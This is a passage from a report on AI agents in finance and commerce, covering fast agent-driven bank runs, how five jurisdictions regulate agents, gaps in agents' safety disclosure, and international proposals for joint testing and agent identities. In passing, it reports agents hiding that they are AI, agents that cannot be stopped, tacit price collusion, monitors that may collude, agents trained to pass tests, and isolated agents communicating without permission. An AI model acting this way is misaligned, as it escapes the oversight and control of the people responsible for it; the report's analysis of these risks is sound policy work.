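On November 16, 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), raised this possibility at a conference on AI in finance. His speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), contrasted customers who once had to make transfers themselves with agents that could spot "yield differentials or stability signals" and move money on their own. The result could be "runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*), too fast for banks to find cash or for regulators to step in.

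Barr also mentioned that banks had found unvetted agents in customers' accounts. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports his warning that even legitimate agents that do what their customers want could speed up a run. Like officials at the Bank of England, he worried that traders' AI models could react in the same way as one another, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Agents that manage savings could do the same.

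He described what could happen but gave no example of agents draining a bank. A Fed report published three days earlier adds little support. About 87% of the people the Fed consulted for it named AI as a major risk to the financial system, but they cited cyberattacks, the financing of the AI industry and a possible fall in share prices.

### Sweeping cash and crowding payments

An agent can respond to a yield differential, or gap between interest rates, even when no depositor is afraid. In cash sweeping, an agent keeps moving idle money to whichever account pays the most interest. A customer with $10,000 in an account that pays 0.5% would earn $350 more a year at 4%. Agents that sweep cash would end what Davidovic and Tourpe, citing the consulting firm McKinsey, call the "inertia dividend", the money banks earn because many people never switch accounts.

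Savers would benefit, but banks would have to pay more for deposits and could rely on them less. Sweeping agents could help or hurt a struggling bank. If it raised its rate, they might bring in money when it needed some, but they would move that money out as soon as a rival paid more.

Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that agents could strain the payment system by paying at the same time. Banks often settle large payments to each other one by one, using money they hold at the central bank, and each bank uses what it receives to fund what it sends. Suppose two banks each send the other ten payments of $500 million in a day. If they take turns, each needs only about $500 million to start with. If the first bank sends all its payments at nine in the morning and the second sends all of its at three, the first needs $5 billion. Without that much, the first bank may be unable to pay until the afternoon,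 even though neither bank loses money over the day.

AI agents that move savings to whichever account pays the most could cause a bank run if they all reacted to a new rate at once. Banks' own agents might help manage the withdrawals. Davidovic and Tourpe cite findings from the Bank for International Settlements that generative AI can keep a reserve of cash and prioritize urgent payments without special training. But if every bank's agent held back payments while it waited for others to pay, payments between banks would stop.

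### The same withdrawals at different speeds

A hypothetical bank has $15 billion in ready cash and can raise $10 billion more each day by selling bonds and borrowing against its loans. AI agents control $30 billion of its deposits, and all decide to withdraw the money. The one-hour case assumes that the bank raises its $10 billion evenly over an eight-hour day.

| Time in which agents withdraw $30 billion | Cash the bank can find in that time | Result |
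|---|---|---|
| Five days | $65 billion | The bank pays everyone |
| One and a half days | $30 billion | The bank just manages |
| One hour | About $16 billion | The bank is about $14 billion short |

A bank that holds cash *C* and raises *R* a day can meet steady withdrawals totaling a larger sum *W* only if they are spread over at least (*W* − *C*)/*R* days. In this example, that is (30 − 15)/10, or a day and a half. The bank's loans are equally good in all three cases.

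The example is pessimistic in assuming that every agent leaves. If half of them stayed, the bank could pay the other half from ready cash within the hour. As with the errors of trading agents, the danger depends on how closely the agents' decisions are correlated. But the example also assumes that customers without agents stay calm, when they too would have good reason to leave once the bank missed a payment. Lenders might also refuse to lend the bank the $10 billion.

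### How likely such a run is

For now, agents almost certainly control too little money to cause a bank run. If the average customer has $10,000 in the account, moving $30 billion would take three million customers at one bank, all of whom let an agent move their savings without asking. Most banks do not yet offer agents more than read-only access, and nobody has published a count of the accounts that agents can move money from. The experts in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) see technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to an agent such as Muse emptying banks any time soon. Agents could eventually reduce that inertia, but customers still have to set one up and trust it with their savings.

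Deposit insurance is a stronger objection, because it would still apply if agents became common. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each US bank. Barr spoke of retail customers, most of whom have far less than that and would lose nothing if their bank failed. Agents that manage companies' cash would be more dangerous, since a firm may keep millions in one account to pay its staff, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did. But such an agent could make runs less likely by splitting the money between many banks in advance, so that insurance covered all of it.

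Dybvig told the Olin Blog that complete deposit insurance would be better than limited insurance. But it would be expensive. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a summary on beSpacific of the Fed inspector general's review. Fully insured depositors would also have less reason to avoid reckless banks.

Deposit insurance does not stop agents from moving money to get a better rate. If together they moved $30 billion out of a bank in the same hour, the bank would be short of cash even though nobody doubted its soundness. However, these agents have little reason to rush, because a rate 3.5 percentage points higher earns less than an extra dollar a day on $10,000.

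Transfer limits therefore cost savers little and can help a bank a great deal. Suppose each of the three million customers can send at most $2,500 a day online. The agents can then withdraw $7.5 billion on the first day, half the bank's ready cash, and need four days to complete their withdrawals. Real limits differ between banks and are often higher for businesses. Business deposits are also more likely to be uninsured, so the limits probably do least to slow the customers most likely to run.

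Agents might also make panics less likely. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, another Fed governor, Cook (2026), cites the trading game in which language models followed the crowd less than people did, and suggests that such agents could lead to fewer price bubbles. An agent that checks a rumour against a bank's accounts could likewise stop a false story from starting a run.

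But that game was about investments, where a player can profit by ignoring a mistaken crowd, whereas an uninsured depositor who does so can lose everything. Suppose an agent at the bank with 100 customers knows that a rumour is false but expects 40 customers to believe it. Waiting would pay $856, so the agent should withdraw the $1,000 now. Good judgment therefore helps prevent a run only while agents expect others to show it too. By the same reasoning, the agent should leave the deposit in the bank if it is insured.

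### Safeguards that work in minutes

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank the day after the run began. If a run lasted only an hour, they would probably not have time to confer before it ended. Only safeguards that are set up beforehand and take effect automatically could work at that speed.

Deposit insurance is one safeguard against bank runs. Central bank credit is another, if the bank has already pledged its loans as security and can borrow against them at once. With $15 billion of such credit, the bank in the example could pay all $30 billion within the hour, and customers who knew this would have less reason to withdraw their money. The credit would not save a bank whose loans had gone bad.

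Software can also slow withdrawals. A cap of $2 billion an hour on all transfers by agents would spread the $30 billion over 15 banking hours, enough time for the bank to find almost $34 billion. As with the bank that stops paying after 20 withdrawals, someone with an urgent bill may be stuck in the queue, so the bank could exempt small payments, rent and wages. It would also do better to apply the cap every day, since customers might take a new one as a sign of trouble.

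Human approval is too slow to control trading software, but it suits bank runs better because delay helps the bank. If each customer has to confirm a large transfer, many will not see the request within the hour, and some will decide to stay. But a message such as "Your agent is asking to move your money out of this bank" could also frighten customers who had not heard of any trouble.

Barr's list of guardrails includes strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. Authentication would keep out impostors but would not slow a run by genuine agents. The other two could, provided that customers consent to each large transfer rather than giving the agent blanket permission in advance.

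### What would show the risk growing

The most useful figure would be the largest sum that agents could withdraw from a bank in an hour, divided by the cash the bank can pay out in that hour. In the example, this ratio is 30/16.25, or about 1.8, without transfer limits, and 7.5/16.25, or about 0.5, with the daily limit of $2,500. A regulator could worry about any bank where the ratio approached one, especially if much of the money was uninsured.

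Banks already know how much cash they have and what their transfer limits are. They would also need to know which customers let an agent move money without approval, and which company's model each agent uses. A ratio of 1.8 is more alarming if one provider's agent controls all the money than if the money is spread over ten agents that behave differently.

Banks could use ordinary changes in interest rates to test whether depositors' inertia is disappearing. When a rival raises its savings rate by a quarter of a point, a bank could compare how much agent-controlled money and how much customer-managed money leaves in the first hour. If the agents' share of these early withdrawals grew from year to year, that would indicate that inertia is disappearing. Operators of payment systems could check for similar growth in the volume of payments in their busiest minute.

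Davidovic and Tourpe want authorities to monitor agents' behaviour and payment flows in real time, but a bank can report only the agents it recognises. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank would classify the customer's deposits as slow to leave until the agent moved them.

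## How separate countries regulate AI agents

Countries differ on whether AI agents must identify themselves and who is responsible for their mistakes. Identification matters to banks because they cannot measure how much money agents could withdraw unless they can tell agents from customers. The European Union has binding legislation on AI, while the UK mostly applies its existing consumer law. The US government is developing technical standards and leaves much of the law to the states. Singapore has a voluntary framework for companies, and China has published guidelines that are mostly plans for future rules.

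### What each government has adopted

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent usually contains a general-purpose AI model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. A ban on harmful manipulation already covers agents, and disclosure rules have applied since August 2, 2026. Stricter requirements for high-risk systems will follow in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. In April, its AI Office was still assessing the new risks from agents, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*.

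In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which explains how consumer law applies to agents. The guidance adds no new duties, but a firm that breaks the existing ones can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The main federal work on AI agents in the US is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not police companies. In February 2026, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

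Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, published its framework for agentic AI in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued guidelines on AI agents on May 8, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines both restrict and promote agents, and list 19 uses that the government wants to encourage.

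| | EU | UK | US | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Providers and business users, each for their own duties | The business using the agent | Mostly a matter for state law | The organisation deploying the agent | Details still to come |
| Must the agent identify itself? | Yes, to people | If it could affect a customer's decision | Sometimes, under state law | Its actions should be traceable | Registration and digital identities planned |
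| Must a human approve? | Oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Regular human checks expected | No general federal rule | Recommended for payments and other irreversible actions | The user keeps the final say |
| Who keeps records or reports incidents? | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful models | Firms should monitor their agents | Some states require reports from major model developers | Firms should log agents' actions | Traceability planned for key uses |
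| What covers agents of different firms? | Mostly general law | General law | Standards in development | A warning about collusion and limits of testing | Shared protocols planned |

### Who answers for an agent's act

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. If a shop's refund agent refuses to take back a faulty kettle, the shop has broken the law and cannot send the customer to the software supplier.

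The rules for businesses also apply to companies that offer shopping agents. In one of the CMA's examples, a company offers an agent that finds customers the cheapest deal. The company must disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. A company whose agent compares coffee grinders but cannot search Amazon would presumably have to tell users so.

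The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A person who uses an agent for private shopping is not a deployer, so has none of these duties. The Act does not determine who pays for a bad purchase, so a European shopper relies on consumer law, which lets her withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, even if an agent placed the order.

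In the US, state law usually determines who is liable when AI causes harm. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) focuses more on how a firm divides responsibility internally and with its suppliers. It advises firms to settle security and performance obligations in contracts, and to ask suppliers for logs and a separate identity for each agent. If a firm cannot get these, the framework advises it to consider another product or give the agent less to do. This advice is sensible for a bank, but a small shop may have no bargaining power over the company that makes its agent.

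China's guidelines call for separating three kinds of decisions: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone (translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The guidelines do not yet specify which kind a €50 purchase would be.

### Telling people, but not machines

The EU has the most detailed disclosure rule. An agent that deals with people must tell them that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Paul Weiss. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which covers an earlier draft of the guidelines, adds that the agent must tell third parties it deals with during a task, and that calling it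 an "assistant" is too vague. If a shopper's agent phones a restaurant, for example, it should tell the person who answers that it is an AI and whom it is calling for.

The Commission approved the text of these guidelines on July 20. The guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), though the duties themselves did not depend on that adoption.

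*The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, published by AAIF, an industry group for agent standards, explains that the disclosure rule does not cover an agent that communicates only with another machine. The rule therefore leaves out much of commerce, because an agent that logs in to a bank's website or fills in a shop's order form may never communicate directly with a person. So it would not have helped the American banks that found unvetted agents in their customers' accounts.

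The UK's CMA wants firms to tell customers about an agent if knowing that it is AI might affect their decisions. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from using a bot to sell something online while deliberately misleading the buyer about whether the bot is human.

In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), published in February, NIST asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last or expire with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's cryptographic keys. A permanent identity makes it easier for a bank to block a misbehaving agent, but it also makes it easier to track the agent's user from shop to shop. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*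 (2026).

China's guidelines propose exploring a more centralised approach, in which registration platforms would let others look up an agent's identity, developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. This could help a shop recognise an unfamiliar agent.

### What human approval means

Singapore's framework is the most specific about when an agent should stop and ask for human approval. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes decisions, for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can set further limits, such as requiring their approval for purchases above a certain amount. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

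IMDA also suggests ways to detect people who approve everything without reading. Firms can measure how often reviewers reject a request and how long they take. If an employee approves 500 purchases a day, spends two seconds on each and never rejects one, the approvals are probably worthless. These measures are not conclusive, since a very reliable agent would also produce few rejections.

By its own account in the framework, the automation firm Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do and whether staff could reverse it. Dayos says its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. A retailer could sort orders the same way, but recovering goods from a customer is harder than resetting a password.

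The CMA also wants a "human in the loop", but uses the phrase more loosely. In its examples, an experienced person regularly reviews what the agent has done, which can happen after a customer has received a wrong answer. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. It lists hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses, but not ordinary shopping.

China's guidelines give users the right to know what an agent decides on its own and the final say over those decisions. Taken literally, the final say would be hard to exercise over trading or pricing agents that act within seconds, unless users can do so by setting limits in advance or reversing decisions later.

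### Records and reports of failure

A mistaken purchase would probably not reach a regulator in any of these places unless the customer complained. The AI Act will require automatic logs and reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems once those provisions apply, and providers of the most powerful models already have reporting duties. But a serious incident means harm such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent's order for 5,000 unwanted grinders would be unlikely to qualify. US state laws that require developers of powerful models to report incidents also focus on severe harm.

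In its guidance, the CMA expects firms to monitor their agents and correct problems quickly, especially where an agent deals with many people, but it does not ask them to report the problems. IMDA recommends logs and automatic alerts, which stay inside the firm. China's plans go further for sensitive sectors, where authorities could require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. Because agents are software, a provider could withdraw a faulty one from every user at once. But for everyday uses, the Chinese guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms.

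### "Systemic risk" in the AI Act

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently from the finance literature, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its autonomy, its use of tools and the number of its users.

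Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August.

Interactions between agents can create risk even when the models aren't powerful, as happened with the cheap models in Lee's simulated markets and the old models in the ambulance experiment. A model can also exceed the threshold and count as a systemic risk under the Act even if no shop or bank uses it.

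The two kinds of risk overlap when many agents run on one powerful model. A provider that corrects a flaw in the model also removes a cause of correlated mistakes. The Commission expects providers of such models to take agentic use into account. But a provider can examine only its own model, not how a shop has instructed its agent or which rival agents that agent will meet, and the Act assigns nobody to examine the market as a whole.

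The May revision by Singapore's IMDA added a section on risks among several agents, such as pricing agents at different organisations that settle on high prices after observing each other. IMDA also acknowledges that firms find it harder to test for such outcomes when they cannot inspect the other organisation's system. China's guidelines call for research on conflict resolution and trusted connections between agents, as well as common protocols. Neither document requires anyone to monitor a market for these risks.

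### How little developers publish

Outsiders have trouble judging even single agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used public sources and correspondence with developers to document 30 widely used agents, selected from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be able to pursue a broad goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change something outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to be usable without programming skills and show evidence of influence, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

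The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each specialist covered the same topics for all the agents to keep the standards consistent, and a second person checked every entry. They used "none" when a feature was definitely absent and "none found" when they could find no public information about it.

Eight of the 45 entries for each agent concerned safety, or 240 across all 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of these (56%). Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers could point to reports on the underlying model, but those do not show what happens once the model has a browser, a memory and a payment card. For Perplexity's Comet, the browser in the dispute with Amazon, the researchers found no safety evaluation of the agent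 and no outside testing, even though it was among the most autonomous in the index.

The index also shows how far practice was from the disclosure regulators want. For 21 agents, the researchers found no evidence that the agent reveals by default that it is AI. Six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Seven published stable identifiers and internet addresses that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to be stopped.

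A developer with an empty entry may have run tests and kept the results private. Only 23% of the companies responded to the researchers, and four gave substantive comments. The index also describes the market on December 31, 2025, before Muse and Dots existed and before the EU's disclosure rule applied. It leaves out agents built for one purpose, such as shopping in a single store. Some of the figures have probably improved. However, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found the same pattern in *The AI Agent Index*, with ample information about what agents can do and little about their safety.

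Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting may not be enough. Their data also show a weakness in the British approach. The CMA tells firms to check the agents they buy, but a firm can hardly check an agent whose maker publishes nothing about its safety and may not answer questions.

### One purchase in four countries

Suppose a buyer in Munich wants a camera with a lens for at most €600. She uses an agent from a company in California, which negotiates with the sales agent of a shop in Manchester. The sales agent wrongly says that a €580 camera comes with a lens, and the buyer's agent accepts. The price is below her limit, so her mandate does not stop the order, and a payment company in Singapore transfers the money.

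The AI Act covers the Californian company because it offers its agent in the EU, and the company had to make sure the buyer knew she was dealing with AI. This rule did not apply to the conversation between the two agents. If the shop aims its sales at German customers, German consumer law still protects the buyer, and she can probably return the camera. But a German authority cannot simply order a shop in Manchester to hand over its sales agent's records.

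The CMA could obtain those records, and it would treat the false statement as the shop's own. It is less clear whether the shop misled a consumer, because British law on misleading sales concerns the consumer's decision, and here her agent received the false statement and made the decision. The CMA's guidance is written for businesses whose agents deal with people, and it does not address this situation. The shop's records also do not show why the buyer's agent believed the claim.

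That information is in the agent provider's logs in California, which NIST has no power to demand. The buyer could sue the provider, which could not avoid liability by blaming its AI. But cost and compulsory arbitration would hinder a claim over a missing lens, just as they would in the dispute over the $900 laptop.

The payment company in Singapore sees that €580 went to a genuine shop under a valid mandate. Its supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, would have no reason to object. IMDA recommends a human check before an irreversible payment, but its framework is voluntary. Even with a check, a person who saw only the price would have approved the payment.

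A returns department can handle one missing lens. But if 200 shops in 20 countries use the same faulty sales agent and each sells 50 cameras this way, 10,000 buyers are misled, with 500 buying from shops in each country. If one buyer in 20 complains to the authority in the shop's country, each authority receives 25 complaints about ten different shops and could easily mistake them for ordinary carelessness. Together, the 500 complaints would point to the shared agent, because they all contain the same false claim. The company that makes the agent might notice the pattern first, but it may be in yet another country, and none of the authorities could count on hearing about it.

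### Whether existing law is enough

The UK's approach is technology-neutral, meaning that the same rules apply whatever tool a business uses. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* says the CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision. This has clear advantages. A customer wrongly refused a refund loses the same money whether a clerk or a program refused it. Neutral rules also apply to new products immediately, whereas the EU's high-risk rules will take effect years after the AI Act became law. And a special law would have to define agents, and companies could design their products to fall outside the definition. The Commission says that the boundary between agents and other AI is blurry.

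Lawyers can also clarify old rules without replacing them. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about liability for harm caused by AI. Reed and colleagues point to another approach, a United Nations model law on automated contracts. It binds users of an automated system to the transactions the system makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. For example, a shop that received an order for 400 cameras from a private buyer's agent could not simply ship them and keep the money, because it should have realised that the order was a mistake.

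Reed and colleagues reply that much regulation is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that people at the regulated firm can foresee risks and control them. A firm's liability for the failure of a machine or a human agent often depends on whether the firm could have foreseen the problem and took reasonable precautions. If nobody could have predicted what an AI agent did, a victim who must prove carelessness may have no claim. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for the UK's financial regulator, raises a similar concern about delegated decisions over which nobody had "meaningful human control".

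Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to the companies that supply the AI, because knowledge of a system's weaknesses is spread along the supply chain. They would leave the main responsibility with the firm that uses the system. Microsoft, which sells AI models, funded their research but would gain little from that recommendation.

Their objection is strongest where liability depends on fault and weaker where a firm's duty is strict. A shop that sold a camera without the promised lens owes the customer a remedy even if it could not have foreseen its sales agent's mistake, so existing consumer law can handle many of the complaints that shopping agents are likely to cause.

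Technology-neutral law works less well for harm that arises from interactions between agents, such as tacit collusion or a bank run made up of lawful transfers. Treating an agent like an employee would not help in either case, because an employee who did the same thing would not be breaking the law.

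## The case for an international response

National law is poorly suited to dealing with harm that arises between agents, especially when they belong to companies in different countries. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue that governments should deal with such harm together. They write mainly about peace and security, with examples such as agents running a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens, but most of their reasoning also applies to shops and banks.

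Boulanin and colleagues point out that agents can deal with one another online without human intervention, so even agents that serve their users well can cause harm together. Testing for this requires agents from several companies, but most companies test only their own. Protections also tend to cost more once a technology is in wide use, so governments should act while agents are new.

The essay's argument also depends on the unstated premise that the companies and countries whose agents cause harm do not bear all of that harm themselves. If they did, they would have reason enough to prevent it without an international agreement.

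### How problems cross borders

Agents can do business across borders, as the camera buyer in Munich and the shop in Manchester did, but nobody has published figures on how often this happens. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society, argues in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that the harm agents cause can easily cross borders because agents act online.

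Most cases so far have stayed within one country. American banks found agents in their customers' accounts, and German petrol stations charged German drivers more. Boulanin and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent and put its cost at about $1 trillion, although the market recovered most of that sum the same day. The crash is good evidence that programs can do damage together, but it took place on US exchanges, and US regulators changed the rules afterwards without a treaty.

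Shared models are a better reason to expect international problems. Breeden warned that the effects of new AI capabilities can spread between countries through common technology, global financial firms and market infrastructure. Suppose one savings agent is popular in 20 countries, and an update makes it misread rumours about banks. Savers in Brazil and Japan could withdraw money in the same hour even though their agents never communicated. Each country's regulator would see a run on a local bank and might look for a local cause.

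The essay's account of agents' abilities is already out of date. Boulanin and colleagues described agents as limited to fairly simple tasks like managing calendars and booking flights. They also cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. By Breeden's account, the doubling time had shortened to around four months in 2024 and may now be shorter still. Over a year, task length grows a little more than threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. The faster growth supports the call to act soon, but it does not show that much commerce depends on agents, since Stripe's $20 million in holiday orders came well after these advances.

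### Who can test agents together

Boulanin and colleagues write that no framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories. Independent researchers such as Lee, and Liang and Xu, have since run modest tests of this kind without a framework, by having models from several companies compete or negotiate.

However, these researchers tested models, not finished products. Outsiders usually cannot see the instructions and safeguards that turn a model into a shopping agent, or try the next version before its release. The number of possible combinations also makes testing difficult. The 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index form 435 possible pairs and 27,405 possible groups of four. Each time one company updates its agent, 29 of the pairs and 3,654 of the groups need a new test. Even with four models and four sellers, Lee tested only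 11 of the 35 possible mixtures.

A test centre would therefore have to choose the most common or most worrying combinations. To do that, it would need to know which agents interact in the market.

One large country could do much of this work alone. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, and could legally require them to submit their agents to joint tests. But the tests would leave out Chinese agents, and other governments would have to trust American results. So no single laboratory or state can test everything, though several could test a useful part.

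### Who pays for harm and who pays to prevent it

Suppose a test costs €20 million and would reveal a fault that costs shoppers €100 million, spread evenly over ten countries. If one country pays for the test, it spends €20 million to save its own shoppers €10 million, so no country has a reason to pay alone. If all ten share the bill, each spends €2 million and saves €10 million. Each would do better still if the other nine paid, so they may need an agreement that commits each to paying its share.

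A country that bears a share *s* of a harm *H* gains from paying for a test of cost *c* alone only if

*sH* > *c*.

In this example, it would need to bear more than 20% of the harm. A market as large as the EU or the US might bear that much. If it paid for the test and the maker fixed the fault, everyone else would benefit for free. International agreement therefore matters most for harm that is spread thinly across many countries.

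Companies face a similar calculation. An agent's maker may lose customers after a fault, but it does not usually pay for the losses of people who dealt with its agent through another company's agent. A law that made the maker pay the full €100 million would give it a strong reason to buy the test. The banks' new terms and the cost of small lawsuits make it harder to recover losses from the maker, and when two agents cause harm together but neither is faulty, a court may find neither maker liable.

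### Whether acting early is cheaper

Boulanin and colleagues give no figures for their claim that late repairs cost more, and the claim is only partly true of commercial agents. A company can update its agent for every user overnight, so a fault in one popular agent may be cheaper to correct than a fault in a car.

Shared standards for identification and record-keeping are harder to change than the behaviour of a single product, so waiting to set them is more expensive. Suppose a shop has to spend €1,000 to make its checkout read an agent's credential. The total cost is €1 million if 1,000 shops take orders from agents, and €1 billion if a million do. The first shops to pay also gain little until most agents carry the credential.

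Circuit breakers, deposit insurance and limits on transfers all work within one country, so the claim that "fragmentary governance efforts can only be ineffective" is overstated. An international response is needed only where a country cannot monitor activity or enforce rules by itself.

### Tests and incident reports

Boulanin and colleagues propose testing agents from rival companies together in secure, neutral environments, often called sandboxes. They suggest three possible coordinators: the International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency), the international network of AI safety institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group).

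Such a test could build on the simulated town in which agents ordered meals from restaurants. Each company would connect its finished agent to the market while keeping the model on its own servers. The operator would run the market with one company's agents at a time and then with mixtures, to distinguish an agent's own faults from those that appear only when different companies' agents interact. The operator could then add a shock, such as a false report about a seller or an update to half the agents, and measure how much prices and orders changed.

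Companies that know the test scenarios might train their agents to pass them, so the operator would have to keep some scenarios secret. Joint tests of pricing agents could also create the problem they are meant to detect, because if rival sellers gave the operator their real costs and sales, it would hold the same kind of confidential data as RealPage did. The operator should use invented data instead.

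Incident reports in a common format would help authorities with problems that tests miss, though Boulanin and colleagues do not propose them. In the case of the missing camera lenses, if the authorities in all 20 countries recorded the product, the model version, the false statement and the sum lost on the same form, a simple search would link all 500 complaints to one faulty sales agent.

A rule that required companies to report only losses above €10,000 would miss all of those buyers, who paid €580 each, but requiring reports of every loss would overwhelm the authorities with ordinary mistakes. Companies could instead report small incidents automatically as coded entries, and officials would investigate only when many similar ones arrived together. Companies would need to remove customers' names before the entries crossed a border.

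### Identities and norms

Boulanin and colleagues also propose a unique identity for each agent. Countries would have to agree on what an issuer checks and how it withdraws a credential. Otherwise a shop in Manchester could not tell how far to trust a credential issued in California. Countries would not need a single world register.

Identification is harder when agents hire other agents. JPMorgan Chase suggests that, in some cases, firms may need to know which person, service or other agent invoked, approved or supervised an agent. If a shopper's agent hires a price-comparison agent abroad, records of this would let an investigator follow the chain in both directions.

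Another proposal is a "social contract" of behavioural norms for agents. Boulanin and colleagues do not set out its terms, but the experiments suggest some candidates. One is a rule that Paliskara and colleagues tested, which required agents to read their messages before paying. A restaurant platform could also bar an agent from holding more than one table for the same evening.

Such norms are most likely to work if software enforces them, since simply telling agents not to collude failed in *Institutional AI*. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest controlling agents' access to communication networks and using other agents to monitor them, but recognise that the monitors might collude with the agents they watch. Controls on communication also need checking, since the evaluator METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated without permission.

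### Partly separate markets for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a more drastic proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They want to let AI agents trade with one another in markets partly closed off from the ordinary economy. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI agents.

They call a set of such markets a sandbox economy and classify it by whether it was designed or arose on its own, and by how permeable it is, meaning how strongly events inside it affect the outside world and vice versa. They expect current trends to produce an unplanned and highly permeable agent economy, which in practice means agents buying and selling in ordinary markets. A crash among agents could then spread directly to the rest of the economy.

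One barrier could be a separate currency. Suppose each of a million users exchanges €50 for credits that only agents can spend. The agents could then lose at most €50 million of their users' money, however fast they trade. People would oversee the exchange of credits for euros and could slow it down if the agents began to behave strangely.

In one scenario Tomašev and colleagues describe, two users want the same holiday accommodation. One user's agent gives way in exchange for credits from the other agent, and it can spend them later on something its user cares about more.

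To make such a market fair, they adapt an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone starts with equal credits, and the result passes an "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Suppose Anna and Ben have 100 credits each. Anna pays 70 for a hotel by the beach and keeps 30, while Ben pays 40 for one by the station and keeps 60. The result passes if Anna prefers the beach hotel and 30 credits to the station hotel and 60, and Ben prefers the reverse. Equal credits do not guarantee equal chances, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly.

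The barrier also has a large gap. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless, since users want real hotel rooms. If agents used their credits to reserve every room in a town, travellers without agents would have nowhere to stay, even though no extra money had changed hands.

Separate markets would need wide agreement, because no single actor controls how permeable the agent economy is. A shop that accepts euros directly from agents gains customers while others bear part of the risk. A country that insisted on separate markets could lose business to one that did not. The idea seems more practical for things agents buy mainly from other agents, such as computing time, than for consumer goods such as coffee grinders.

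### What international bodies have done so far

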